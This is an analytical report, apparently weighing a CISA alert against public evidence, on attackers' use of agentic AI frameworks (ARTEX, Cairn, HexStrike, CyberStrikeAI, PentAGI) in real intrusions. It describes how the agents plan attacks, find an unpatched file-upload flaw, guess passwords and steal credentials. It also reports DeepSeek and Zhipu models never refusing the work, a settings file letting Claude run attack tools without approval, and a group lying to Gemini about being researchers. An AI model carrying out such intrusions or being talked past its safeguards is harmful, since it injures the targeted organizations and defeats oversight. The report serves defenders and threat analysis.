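The FBI footnotes the same source for both ConnectWise and the three-hour figure, almost certainly Microsoft's post of 21 October. The FBI measures the time "from initial targeting to privileged access", and Greig's account of Microsoft's findings has nearly the same phrase.

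The figure describes Storm-0940's wider campaign, which began in September, rather than the ConnectWise attack in particular, and it covers only the intrusions that succeeded. Reporters disagree about how common such speed was. Greig writes "in multiple instances", EconoTimes "several attacks" and Coker "often". "Often" is the strongest claim and has the least support, since no account gives the number of fast intrusions or the total.

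A comparison with the group's earlier work would be more informative. Storm-0940 was breaking into organizations for about five years before ARTEX existed, and Microsoft has tracked it for some of that time. Three hours is a large improvement if a break-in used to take the group two days, but a small one if it took four hours, in which case ARTEX's value lay in attacking many targets at once. The news accounts of Microsoft's post don't report how long the group's earlier break-ins took.

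The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security has published a figure similar to Microsoft's three hours for some of the intrusions it dealt with. This may be independent confirmation, because a national response agency sees cases that Microsoft doesn't. But Storm-0940 attacked hundreds of organizations around the world, and the Canadian responders may have worked on some of the same break-ins as Microsoft.

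## Cairn: intrusions in aerospace, defence, semiconductors and universities

Cairn is the second tool on CISA's list, after ARTEX. Between 12 and 20 November 2026, Google, Amazon and the security company Palo Alto Networks each described intrusions in which attackers had used it. Amazon's case matters most for judging CISA's alert. CISA says that AOFs don't change which vulnerabilities attackers target, but the attackers' agents in Amazon's case apparently found a software flaw that nobody had reported.

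### How Cairn plans an intrusion

Cairn is open source and, like ARTEX, has legitimate uses. Amazon describes it as a research and problem-solving engine for defenders, according to Bot Mutiny's *Amazon* (2026). *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026), a post from the security company NorForge, argues that "penetration testing engine" is too narrow a description because people can give Cairn other kinds of problems. The press has identified ARTEX's developer, but the main news accounts of the Cairn intrusions don't say who released the tool.

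An operator starts a Cairn project by entering an origin (the starting point) and a goal. The agents work towards the goal through facts (what they have discovered) and intents (what they have decided to do next). They post the facts on a shared board that every agent on the project can read, and the operator can post hints there. According to Zorz (2026), in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*, the model reviews the facts so far, picks one next action and runs it, and Cairn records the result as a new fact.

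A failed attempt also counts as a fact, so the next attempt can try something else. The agents don't need a plan that puts reconnaissance before initial access. They will usually work in that order anyway, because they can't attack a system they haven't found.

ARTEX also keeps a shared record, but it has specialized agents and divides an attack into steps. Eyal Sela of the security company Gambit told Greig (2026), in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*, that Cairn "has no internal structuring for cybersecurity". He considers Cairn more significant than ARTEX because a general-purpose tool is less predictable.

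The lack of structure probably has drawbacks too, since agents without a set procedure can spend hours on a dead end. Attackers can also restore some structure. In the campaign that Palo Alto Networks investigated, the attackers had added a pack of exploitation skills that the public version of Cairn lacks.

### Semiconductor, defense and civil society targets

The earliest of the three reports, published on 12 November, is *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) by Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team. Unit 42 found that attackers had used Cairn for 25 operations against at least 19 organizations in August and September. The attackers gained unauthorized access or retrieved data at 10 of the organizations.

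Seven of the targets were in the supply chain for semiconductors and advanced manufacturing, three in defense or defense policy, and four in human rights and civil society. Unit 42 didn't name any of the targets. The campaign was aimed at US defense and semiconductor companies, according to *China-nexus actor uses AI tool in campaign targeting US defense, semiconductor industries* (Jones, 2026).

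Zorz describes several of the intrusions:

- At a semiconductor company, the attackers guessed a password, created administrator accounts and obtained a lasting access token.
- At an industry standards body, they overwrote a live ballot document and could log in as customers who controlled meetings and votes.
- At a US teachers' union, Cairn logged access to more than a million member records, as well as scrambled staff passwords.

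EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) notes that the evidence doesn't establish that the attackers copied every record they reached. The figures for the union also come from the attackers' own software. They are better than guesses about what an intruder might have seen, but a language model's description of what it found can be wrong.

Unit 42's count of ten victims among 19 targets isn't directly comparable with the figures for Vapor Panda's ARTEX campaign, which planted malware at nine of more than 200 organizations. Planting malware requires a fairly deep intrusion, whereas Unit 42 counted any unauthorized access or retrieval of data. Unit 42's count also doesn't give a success rate for the 25 operations, because the researchers couldn't match each one to a target.

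People chose the campaign's targets and goals, and could step in while an operation was running. Often they typed little more than a web address and a one-line goal, but for one supplier of semiconductor equipment they entered remote-access addresses and shared passwords that someone must have gathered beforehand. They also seem to have compared language models. Thirteen operations used a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, the other twelve used DeepSeek's, and neither company's models refused the work. The attackers switched from DeepSeek's Flash model to its Pro model for repeat attempts on targets that had held out.

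Unit 42 believes that one operator or a small team ran the whole campaign and made attempts against all 19 organizations within two weeks. This is some of the best public evidence for CISA's claim about scale, because it shows how many organizations very few people can target with an AOF. A comparison with the same people working without one would be stronger evidence.

The researchers have moderate confidence that the campaign was intelligence collection connected to China. They based this on the Chinese-language instructions, the use of Chinese models and the choice of targets, but said the evidence didn't confirm that the Chinese government was involved. The models are the weakest of the three clues, because DeepSeek's models are also popular with ARTEX users and their low cost would appeal to attackers from anywhere. The targets are a better clue, although fraudsters would want a million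 union members' records as much as spies would.

### Google's report on aerospace

Google's Threat Intelligence Group published its findings on 16 November in the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). According to Greig, Google had seen Cairn used in intrusions at US aerospace companies. Google also wrote that the tool was good at getting from a target's network address to an operational objective. That matches Unit 42's description, in which a person supplies the target and goal and the agents find the route.

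Greig doesn't name the companies or say how many there were, what they lost or how often the operators intervened. Greig describes several intrusions, while the headline of DiMolfetta (2026), *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*, mentions only one. DiMolfetta's summary mentions Chinese and North Korean hackers, but it covers the whole study, so it is a poor basis for blaming either country for the aerospace case.

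This limited evidence may be the closest public match to part of CISA's statement. The US government counts defense contractors and manufacturers of aircraft parts as critical infrastructure. If CISA helped any of these companies, the intrusions they suffered could be among its "numerous incidents".

Google's study also covers a separate framework, which reportedly exploited flaws without human input after the software's makers had patched them. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what a patch fixed, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. SecurityWeek's headline the next day was that the framework had "autonomously weaponized flaws in real attacks". The web address of The Record's story about the study refers to a Chinese state group "developing" an automated attack tool for espionage, which may be the same framework.

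That sounds more autonomous than Cairn, whose operators supplied prior research for some tasks and could intervene. But "without human input" might describe only the work of turning a known flaw into a working attack, and a person could still have picked the victims. The framework also fits CISA's claim about vulnerabilities very well. If software can use a fix to build an attack soon after the fix is released, defenders have less time to install the update, even though the flaws are the same as before.

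### Amazon's report on universities

On 10 September, Amazon's threat researchers found a Cairn server that its operator had left open to the internet without a login, so they could read the operator's prompts and the agents' output. Amazon published its report on 20 November.

The operator had given Cairn a list of network addresses belonging to universities in East Asia, outside mainland China, and the goal "obtain shell access", which means gaining the ability to run commands on a machine. The campaign began on 8 September and lasted about 48 hours. Amazon declined to name the universities or the country.

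Most of the campaign failed. In one operation, the agents took 148 actions over 16 hours trying to get into a university database, without success. A person could match that pace of one action every six and a half minutes, but not for 16 hours without a break. In another operation, the agents compiled about 80 real usernames from faculty directories, laboratory websites and academic papers, then tested more than 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords. Any script can do the testing, but compiling the usernames used to take a person's time.

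The agents succeeded against a server running an application for medical images. In about 11 minutes, they mapped its functions, tested a file upload feature, and found that it let them write files where they shouldn't have been able to. The speed is the most quoted detail of the case, and some outlets have exaggerated it. Reed (2026), in *SecBlog Weekly 013*, points out that the agents gained full control of the server in a later session, not within 11 minutes as a Dark Reading headline claimed.

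Coverage also differs on how much the agents did alone. Amazon wrote that they planned and adjusted "without the operator choosing each next step". Constantin (2026), in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*, writes that the attacker supplied the targets and one goal and "the agents did the rest". That is a fair description of how the flaw was discovered, but not of the whole campaign. According to Bot Mutiny, during another session the operator gave the agents a connection into a second university's network and told them to attack other machines there.

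Amazon inferred that the attacker breached this second university with the same flaw, because the university ran the same software and the operator already had a way in. Greig reports this as fact. The inference is reasonable, but the agents' records evidently didn't include the break-in.

Amazon has moderate confidence that the attacker was linked to China but does not name a group or government. The prompts were in Simplified Chinese, the timestamps used China Standard Time, and Amazon thought the universities were probably of strategic interest to China. Reed notes that language and clock settings are easy to fake and thinks the choice of targets is the stronger clue.

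The open server is weak evidence that the attacker wasn't a professional spy agency. Snorre examined more than 20 exposed Cairn control panels that were probably malicious. All of them seemed to belong to people who wanted money, and Snorre assumed that state-backed hackers would know how to secure theirs. If that assumption is right, Amazon's attacker wasn't working for a state, but it may give state-backed hackers too much credit.

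### How firm the zero-day is

Amazon has "high confidence" that the flaw was a zero-day, because it found no earlier fix, advisory or mention in vulnerability databases. This search can't rule out that somebody knew about the flaw and kept quiet, but that doesn't matter much here because the flaw had no fix at the time.

Later events support Amazon's report. Amazon didn't name the application, but Reed identified it as MONAI Label, an open-source tool for labeling medical images. Its maintainers published an advisory about a matching flaw on 18 November, credited the discovery to Amazon's disclosure account, and released a fix on 22 November. Reed calls the match an inference, but it is a safe one because Kovacs (2026), in *Amazon*, and Constantin also name MONAI Label, and Greig links to the same advisory.

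The claim that the agents found the flaw themselves relies more on Amazon's account. An operator can post hints on Cairn's shared board, and a hint to look at the upload feature would have made the discovery much less impressive. Amazon read the prompts, though, and described no such hint. Greig's phrases "apparent zero-day" and "allegedly discover" were appropriate on 20 November, but the evidence is now good enough to drop the qualifiers for the university server, though not for the second university.

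The flaw is a path traversal, a type of mistake programmers have known about for decades. The program trusts a file name from a user, which lets the user reach folders that should be off limits. MONAI Label also doesn't require a login unless its owner turns that on. The agents found this new instance of the mistake in specialist software that few attackers had probably examined.

### Does the zero-day contradict CISA?

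On 23 November, a week before it published its alert, CISA added the flaw to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit and set a deadline of 26 November for fixing it. The deadline binds only federal civilian agencies, according to Networks Asia's *Weekly Security Brief* (2026).

The listing doesn't confirm all of Amazon's account. CISA linked only to the maintainers' advisory and fix and didn't say whose attacks it had counted, according to Reed. CISA's separate assessment in the vulnerability's public record still gave the exploitation status as "none", most likely because nobody had updated it.

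Amazon's case contradicts the alert only if CISA meant particular flaws by "the vulnerabilities they target", because the attackers used a flaw nobody knew about until their agents found it. If CISA meant kinds of flaws, its claim holds, since testers were checking for path traversal long before Cairn existed. That reading fits the alert better, because CISA is telling organizations that their existing defenses are still the right ones.

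The other evidence on Cairn favors CISA. Skilled attackers were finding and exploiting unknown flaws long before they had AI agents, and one case doesn't establish a trend. The victims in Unit 42's report had weak passwords, faulty login checks, exposed cloud services and old published flaws. Unit 42 concluded that AI had increased the volume and coverage of attacks but not their complexity. Another Unit 42 report, *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), also found that attackers' agents used standard tools. It adds that the agents left distinct traces, so investigators may sometimes be able to recognize an AOF even when its techniques are ordinary.

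There was a second possible case in May 2026, when Google reported that criminals had a zero-day exploit probably built with AI, according to Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026). The criminals had planned to use it against many victims at once. The Next Web describes the flaw as a high-level design mistake, which is arguably harder to spot than an unchecked file name. But the report came two months before ARTEX appeared, and "built with AI" could mean that someone had help from a chatbot, so the case is better evidence about language models in general than about AOFs.

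CISA's claim would be hard to defend if zero-days became routine in AOF intrusions. If one in five of these intrusions had begun with a flaw that had no fix, compared with one in a hundred before these tools appeared, it would be misleading to tell defenders that the vulnerabilities hadn't changed, even if the techniques still had old names. The evidence against CISA would be stronger if agents regularly found new flaws in widely used, heavily tested software than if they found more in neglected research tools. CISA could settle much of this by publishing the proportion of its own cases that began with a zero-day, which its responders presumably know.

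According to Amazon's report, the agents got in only where they found a new flaw, which should worry defenders more than CISA's sentence suggests. Their password guesses failed, as did their attempt to use Log4Shell, a famous flaw from 2021. Installing every available update would not have protected a university's MONAI Label server, because no update fixed the flaw. The university could have protected the server by requiring a login or taking it off the public internet, and CISA's alert recommends limiting the number of systems that face the internet.

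### Cairn and government networks

None of the three investigations places Cairn inside a government network. The victims Google identified were companies, and those Amazon identified were foreign universities. The closest case is Unit 42's finding that a registration page connected to a defense-policy program exposed about 500 user records, some with military or civilian government email addresses. Those addresses indicate that government employees had signed up for the program, but not that anyone had broken into their agencies' systems. Unit 42 doesn't identify the program, so a government body may have run it.

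Other public reports mostly describe criminals. Gambit's September report, as summarized by Reed, describes an operator who used Cairn and two other AI tools to attack online retailers. The operator compromised at least 27 companies to varying degrees and stole more than 600,000 card records from two of them. Snorre found that a single Chinese-language group had more than 1,100 attack projects on 14 exposed panels. The projects were mostly aimed at organizations in the United States, Japan and Australia, and the group appeared to be after online shops and payment systems. At least three groups had abused Cairn by October, according to *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026).

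As with ARTEX, this kind of research probably overrepresents careless attackers. Amazon and Snorre found servers that their operators had left open, and Gambit recovered a criminal's server.

Victims can see some of what researchers miss, but few have published anything. The AI search company Perplexity did describe a Cairn attack on itself, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *CISA warnt vor KI-Angriffsframeworks*. Cornelißen also reports that Canada confirmed intrusions into government networks in the same week, but doesn't attribute them to Cairn.

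CISA may well have found Cairn in a federal or state network, but it hasn't said so. It doesn't name any tools in its sentence about US incidents.

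## PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI: the other tools CISA named

After ARTEX and Cairn, CISA's list names PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI (spelled CyberStrikeAI by its developer). HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI both predate ARTEX. HexStrike was circulating by early September 2025 and CyberStrikeAI appeared that November, so security companies had about a year to look for misuse before CISA's alert. The companies found criminals discussing HexStrike, state-linked hackers trying it out, and CyberStrikeAI installed on the server of someone who broke into hundreds of firewalls.

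### How the three are built

HexStrike, whose developer uses the name 0x4m4 on GitHub, mainly connects a language model to more than 150 existing security tools. According to Cisco Talos, it works with Claude Code, the code editor VS Code and any other program that supports the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to outside software. The operator types a request into one of these programs, and the model uses the tools to carry it out.

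HexStrike does some coordinating itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Hexstrike-AI Tool to Accelerate Exploitation* describes an orchestration "brain" that turns a vague instruction into a sequence of technical steps suited to the target. SC Media's *HexStrike AI pentesting framework abused to exploit Citrix vulnerabilities* mentions more than a dozen specialized agents, including some that develop exploits and others that hunt for bugs. That number is more meaningful than the 150 tools that the security company Check Point also called "agents," because a scanning program doesn't choose its next action.

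CyberStrikeAI is closer to a complete system, combining more than 100 tools with its own coordinating engine, predefined roles for different kinds of test, and a dashboard. A developer in China who uses the name Ed1s0nZ first uploaded it on 8 November 2025, according to *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*, a post by Team Cymru, a company that monitors internet traffic. The developer calls it a security testing platform.

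PentAGI is also a full system of agents. According to Cisco Talos, it has a web page where the operator can watch the agents work and see the whole attack chain as a graph. Talos classes it as a penetration testing framework, so its stated purpose is the same as the other two tools'.

### HexStrike on criminal forums

Check Point (2025) warned on 3 September that within hours of HexStrike's release, people in underground channels were discussing how to use it against new flaws in Citrix NetScaler, equipment that many organizations use for remote access. Citrix had disclosed the flaws on 26 August, so HexStrike, or at least the version people were discussing, probably came out around the end of that month.

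Check Point wrote that HexStrike "has been claimed to be rapidly repurposed" for exploitation, which fairly describes what people write on forums. In the same sentence, it described the tool as "driving real-world attacks", which needs better evidence, because people on these forums have reasons to exaggerate, such as building a reputation or selling something.

Several outlets used the stronger version in their headlines. SC Media's headline said attackers had "abused" HexStrike to exploit the Citrix flaws, although the article describes criminals discussing it. Thailand's national cyber response team passed on the warning two days later under the title *Hackers Exploit HexStrike AI to Breach New Vulnerabilities* (2025), also citing discussions on the dark web.

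Accounts also differ on how many of the three Citrix flaws were zero-days. Infosecurity Magazine says all three were, but SC Media mentions only one. Citrix had disclosed the flaws before the forum discussions that Check Point reported, so HexStrike hadn't discovered them. The criminals hoped the tool would help them reach vulnerable systems before the owners installed the fix.

Attackers would have needed to be quick, because the number of systems exposed to the most serious flaw fell from 28,000 to nearly 8,000 in the week to 2 September, according to Daily Security Review's *Hackers Turn to HexStrike-AI to Accelerate Exploitation of N-Day Flaws*. An attacker who took ten days to build a working exploit would have missed most of the systems available to one who took an afternoon. That fits CISA's claim about speed, but it doesn't show that anyone exploited the flaw that quickly with HexStrike.

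Google found that Xanthorox, a toolkit criminals sold as custom-made offensive AI, actually ran on HexStrike, other open-source software and public models such as Gemini, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*. Buyers might therefore use HexStrike without knowing it, so searching for its name would miss some of its users.

### HexStrike and state-linked hackers

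Google has published better evidence than the forum posts. In its February 2026 report on AI misuse, Google Threat Intelligence Group said that APT31, a hacking group based in China, used Gemini to analyze vulnerabilities and plan tests. In one case, APT31 was "trialing" HexStrike and had Gemini analyze the results of tests against "specific US-based targets".

This is the closest public link between HexStrike and the United States, but it is weak. Google doesn't identify the targets, so they could be companies, government bodies or both, and it doesn't report that the group got into any of them. Part of the evidence also comes from a story that Google says the group made up, in which the user told Gemini they were a security researcher trying out HexStrike. APT31 had an obvious reason to lie about being a researcher but less reason to lie about which tool it was using, so it probably did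 try HexStrike. How much it relied on the tool is unclear.

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a firmer case, in which a suspected China-linked attacker used HexStrike and another framework, Strix, against a Japanese technology company and a well-known cybersecurity platform in East Asia. HexStrike mapped the targets' systems and selected which scanning tool to run next, while Strix looked for weaknesses and checked whether they were real.

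The attacker had added a separate memory system to keep track of what HexStrike found. ARTEX and Cairn each come with a shared record for this. The need to add one supports the view that HexStrike is mainly a connecting layer and suggests that getting good results from it took some skill.

Google's account covers reconnaissance and testing, and it doesn't report a break-in at either company. The case shows that an attacker used HexStrike against real targets, which is stronger evidence than forum talk, but it doesn't show that anyone gained access with the tool.

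### The FortiGate campaign

FortiGate firewalls, made by the US company Fortinet, control traffic in and out of an organization's network, and employees often connect through them from home. A firewall's settings can include passwords and a map of the network behind it.

*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), published by Amazon Web Services (AWS) on 20 February, describes a campaign against FortiGate devices. Between 11 January and 18 February, a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 of them in over 55 countries. AWS thinks the attacker was one person or a small group, wanted money, and had low to medium skills.

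The attacker got in through administrator login pages that the firewalls' owners had left open to the internet, with weak or reused passwords and no multi-factor authentication. They didn't exploit any flaws in the firewalls. They copied the firewalls' settings and used the passwords stored there to enter the networks behind them. In several organizations, they took the complete database of login credentials. They also targeted backup servers, as ransomware gangs often do to stop victims from restoring their files.

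The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write programs and plan attacks. In one case, they gave a model a victim's full network layout and working passwords, and asked how to reach more machines. But AWS found that they struggled whenever conditions differed from the plan. They couldn't fix a failed exploit and usually moved on to an easier victim. In their notes, they described one organization's main systems as "well-protected".

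AWS had this much detail because the attacker had left plans, victims' data and source code on a publicly accessible server. CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries* reports that outside researchers also examined an exposed server with more than 1,400 files, apparently from the same campaign. They found two custom programs. One connected to stolen firewall accounts and scanned many of the networks behind them at once. The other passed the results to language models, which chose priorities and wrote attack plans. AWS hadn't named the models, but Risky Bulletin's *AI-driven hacking campaign breaches 600 Fortinet devices* reports that researchers identified them as Claude and DeepSeek.

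According to CyberInsider, a settings file on the server also let Claude run certain attack tools without asking for approval. The AI therefore seems to have at least sometimes done more than give advice, although AWS mostly describes a person following AI-written plans. The campaign falls somewhere between getting help from a chatbot and using a full agentic framework.

The researchers report that logs from one run list 2,516 targets in 106 countries, about four times as many devices and twice as many countries as AWS counted. AWS may have counted only confirmed compromises, or the attacker may have obtained some of the firewall settings elsewhere.

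### Did CyberStrikeAI carry out the attacks?

Team Cymru connected CyberStrikeAI to AWS's post, which doesn't mention the tool, by looking up one of the two network addresses AWS had published. It reported on 2 March that the server at this address had been running CyberStrikeAI and, according to Team Cymru's traffic records, had communicated with a FortiGate device.

Team Cymru's evidence establishes that the attacker's server had CyberStrikeAI on it, but not what the tool did. Traffic records show that two machines exchanged data, but they don't normally identify the program responsible. The evidence would look much the same if the attacker had installed the tool, found it confusing, and gone back to their own scripts the next day.

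There are reasons to doubt The Hacker News's (2026) stronger claim that the attacker used CyberStrikeAI "to execute the attacks". AWS read many of the attacker's files and attributed the work to custom scripts and common open-source tools. The researchers who examined the exposed server found custom programs doing the coordination that CyberStrikeAI would otherwise provide. Team Cymru last saw CyberStrikeAI on the server on 30 January, but AWS saw the attacker use the same address until 18 February.

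CyberStrikeAI may still have done some of the early scanning. It runs other people's programs, so a scan it started could look just like one the attacker started by hand. The public evidence shows at most that someone who broke into hundreds of firewalls had CyberStrikeAI and possibly used it.

Team Cymru found 21 IP addresses running CyberStrikeAI between 20 January and 26 February 2026. Sixteen were in China, Singapore or Hong Kong, which is unsurprising because the tool's developer is Chinese. Team Cymru called this a sharp increase in "operational usage", but only the FortiGate attacker's server is tied to a known campaign. The other 20 could have belonged to criminals, professional testers or people curious about a new program.

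The company also believes the developer has "some ties to the Chinese government". In December 2025, Ed1s0nZ shared the tool with a project run by Knownsec, a Chinese security company that reportedly works for the country's intelligence service and military. In January, the developer's profile listed an award from China's national vulnerability database, which the intelligence service oversees. The developer later removed the award, which looks a little suspicious. Still, a Chinese security researcher could easily share a tool with Knownsec and receive such an award without working for the state, and the one attacker known to have used the tool spoke Russian.

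### PentAGI's 700 installations

In November 2026, Cisco Talos found more than 700 copies of PentAGI reachable from the internet, about half the number of ARTEX consoles that Censys counted that month. PentAGI was therefore fairly widespread by the time CISA named it.

Talos counted web pages with "PentAGI" in the title, but like the ARTEX counts, this count is weak evidence about attacks. Talos gives no similar count for HexStrike, which would be harder to find this way because people use it through their own AI programs.

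CISA's alert goes much further than this count by naming PentAGI among the tools attackers have used in intrusions. The alert adds more to the evidence about PentAGI than to the evidence about the other two tools.

### What CISA's naming adds

CISA named five of the many tools available. Resecurity's *When AI Becomes the Attacker* lists seven autonomous tools, of which only PentAGI is certainly on CISA's list. Resecurity's "CyberStrike" may or may not be the same program as CyberStrikeAI. CISA also left out Strix, which Google had seen an attacker use, and the Telegram-controlled Hephaestus, which Talos gives as its example of a fully automated attack chain. CISA may have picked its five because its responders or partners had come across them, or it may have taken some of the names from published research, including the posts it recommends to readers.

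The alert's account of HexStrike is consistent with earlier reporting but slightly stronger, because CISA describes intrusions, while Google had described trials and scanning. ThaiCERT had issued an official warning about the tool almost 15 months earlier, though it wasn't about US networks.

CISA's warning supports the general claim that attackers use CyberStrikeAI, but it doesn't settle what happened in the FortiGate campaign. It doesn't mention that campaign or list the AWS and Team Cymru posts among its resources. Its sentence naming the tools isn't limited to the United States or to any period, so CISA may still have had the campaign in mind.

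The alert doesn't clearly confirm that attackers used any of the three tools against US government networks, because CISA doesn't name tools when it describes the US incidents. If Greig is right that those incidents involved all five tools, CISA disclosed uses of HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI that Check Point, Google, AWS and Team Cymru had not established. Their reports place the tools on forums, in scans of Asian companies, in tests against unidentified US targets and on one criminal's server, but not inside a US agency.

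## What other governments and incident responders report

By the end of November 2026, authorities in Canada, Britain, Switzerland and the European Union had reported attacks by intruders using AI tools. Greig writes that dozens of countries have reported such attacks on government systems and banks. The Canadian government and the European Commission have said publicly that their own networks seem to have been attacked with AI. No US agency appears to have said this publicly about its own networks.

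American, British and Canadian officials describe the threat in similar terms partly because they work together. Canada's cyber agency contributed to CISA's alert, and all three countries belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports that the alliance issued a joint warning about AI and cyberattacks in June. Each agency's own observations are therefore better evidence than its general statements.

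### Canada

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security is part of the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's electronic intelligence agency. The centre published a *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026) about AI agents on 25 October, five weeks before CISA's alert. Its 21 November advisory, *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026), describes the centre's own observations.

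The Cyber Centre reports that servers running ARTEX have targeted Canadian organizations in multiple sectors for several months. The link to ARTEX is firmer here than in most reports, because the Cyber Centre evidently knew what the servers were running rather than inferring it from a victim's logs. It cautions that such targeting is "not an indication of compromise". CISA's "incidents" could include both attempts and break-ins. The Cyber Centre distinguishes between them but doesn't give a number for either.

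The Cyber Centre also analyzed servers around the world that run AI-enabled attack tools. It linked about 46% of them to ARTEX, 28% to CyberStrikeAI and 14% to PentAGI. Like the counts of exposed consoles, these shares are weak evidence of how much the tools are used in attacks. The Cyber Centre found fewer than one PentAGI server for every three running ARTEX, while the counts by Cisco Talos and Censys suggested about one for every two. CyberStrikeAI's share is surprisingly high, since Team Cymru had found only 21 addresses running it in early 2026. Either the tool has spread widely since then or Team Cymru missed many copies.

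The Cyber Centre is clearer than CISA or the FBI about how much the agents do alone. It writes that cyberattacks are "not yet fully autonomous", because people still choose the targets, set the objectives and oversee the operation, while machines do more of the work in between. It also repeats a statement from its ransomware guidance that agentic AI can find weak points, get past defenses, install malware and erase the evidence in a single stream of activity, but this describes only what the technology can do.

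In September, Canada's Cyber Centre warned that attackers were using AI to find and attack industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as pumps and generators. The campaign affected critical infrastructure, the third group in CISA's sentence, including energy, water, chemical and food facilities. The Cyber Centre's summary doesn't name a tool, so it's unclear whether an AOF was involved.

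On 30 November, the date of CISA's alert, the Canadian government said it had detected "unauthorized activity within its networks" over the previous several weeks (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Statement from the Office of the Chief Information Officer*, 2026). It said the activity "appears to be" the work of attackers using AI-enabled tools. Because the activity was inside the networks, at least some attackers had gained access.

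Two days later, the defense minister confirmed that attackers had stolen data, according to SecurityWeek's *Canada Confirms Government Data Stolen in Cyberattack* (2026), an Associated Press report. Foreign Affairs Minister Anita Anand said the breach affected about 125,000 documents. Scott Jones, head of the Communications Security Establishment, said the same day that cyberattacks were becoming a regular part of life but there was no reason to panic (CP24's *'We are not doomed'*, 2026).

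The Canadian government mostly agrees with CISA that the methods are old. It writes that "many of the underlying techniques and vulnerabilities are well known" and that AI helps attackers find and use them more quickly. This is more cautious than CISA's unqualified statement that AOFs don't change the vulnerabilities attackers target, because "many" allows for exceptions such as the previously unknown flaw that Cairn's agents found at a university.

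Canada's three-hour figure may not be independent of Microsoft's, because the Cyber Centre cites Microsoft's work on Storm-0940 in the same advisory.

### Britain

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) on 24 November. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and organizations in multiple sectors were reporting incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks". The NCSC was using that term, which is Google's, a week before CISA did.

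"Marked rise" is as vague as CISA's "numerous", but it has a starting month. Some of the rise may have come from investigators learning to recognize ARTEX. It got little public attention before October, and an investigator who had never heard of it in August could easily have recorded the same activity as ordinary scanning.

The NCSC describes ARTEX as the predominant framework and also names Cairn, PentAGI, RedAmon, Xalgorix and Darkmoon. ARTEX and PentAGI are the only tools that the American, British and Canadian agencies all name. HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI are missing from the British list, though the NCSC says the particular tools matter little because they "come and go".

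The NCSC goes further than CISA in arguing that the methods are familiar. It says that none of the weaknesses are new and that the programs the agents run give a typical attacker no new capability. The agents' advantage comes from how they use those programs. They work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failures and cost little to run.

Low cost matters as well as the "speed and scale" CISA describes. The NCSC attributes it to freely available frameworks combined with cheap open models or with access to commercial ones bought from illegal resellers. A skilled intruder might never have spent a week on a small charity's website because nothing there justified the time. If an agent can try the same site for a few dollars, the charity becomes a reasonable target.

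*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold for further "agent- or human-driven activity". The wording suggests that people sometimes took over after the agents gained access. The NCSC also found that the frameworks were noisy and therefore easy to detect, but warned that future ones might be stealthier.

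A week later, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Despite its title, it is compatible with the earlier post, because it covers the progress of frontier AI models and the earlier post covers incidents that organizations had already reported. Attackers who mostly use cheap models may not yet have the capabilities of the best ones. If so, the NCSC's claim that nothing is new describes autumn 2026 and could become outdated.

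*Security companies are turning away would-be clients* (Kobie, 2026) reports that British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said a November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, used AI. That could mean the attackers used anything from a chatbot to an AOF.

### Switzerland

In *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, published on 24 November, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced its first reports of attacks carried out "with the assistance of an AI agent". The attacks had affected various organizations, including operators of critical infrastructure, in at least two sectors. In every case the NCSC knew of, the attackers had compromised the victim's systems.

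Within four days, the Swiss office's director had told the broadcaster SRF that four of five attacks had breached systems, according to YAC News' *Switzerland confirms first AI-agent attacks, with four of five breaching systems* (2026). By 2 December, the office had confirmed attacks on ten institutions in four sectors, three of them successful, according to Netzwoche's *KI-Agenten greifen zehn Schweizer Institutionen an* (2026). At one university, the attackers took data on about 8,000 users.

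Part of the drop from 100% to 80% to 30% is probably due to the order in which victims report. An organization that finds an intruder in its network calls for help at once, but one whose firewall blocked a burst of odd requests may not check its logs until a national warning describes what to look for.

But late reports of failed attacks can't explain why the number of successes fell from four to three. The office may have reclassified a case, or it may have counted institutions in the later figure, one of which was successfully attacked twice. YAC News may also have got a detail wrong, since it was retelling a broadcast interview.

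Despite this discrepancy, the Swiss figures are more informative than CISA's alert because they include both attempts and successes. They also show how misleading the first few cases can be. If CISA learned of its US incidents mainly from victims asking for help, its total may likewise overrepresent successful attacks.

The Swiss office calls the cases "a shift in the cyber threat landscape" and expects more attacks that are both rapid and successful. That is consistent with CISA's claim about speed, but it doesn't show whether the techniques were old. The phrase "with the assistance of" also leaves unclear how much the agents did alone. Netzwoche's headline, which translates as "AI agents attack ten Swiss institutions", makes the agents sound more independent than that phrase does.

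### The European Commission

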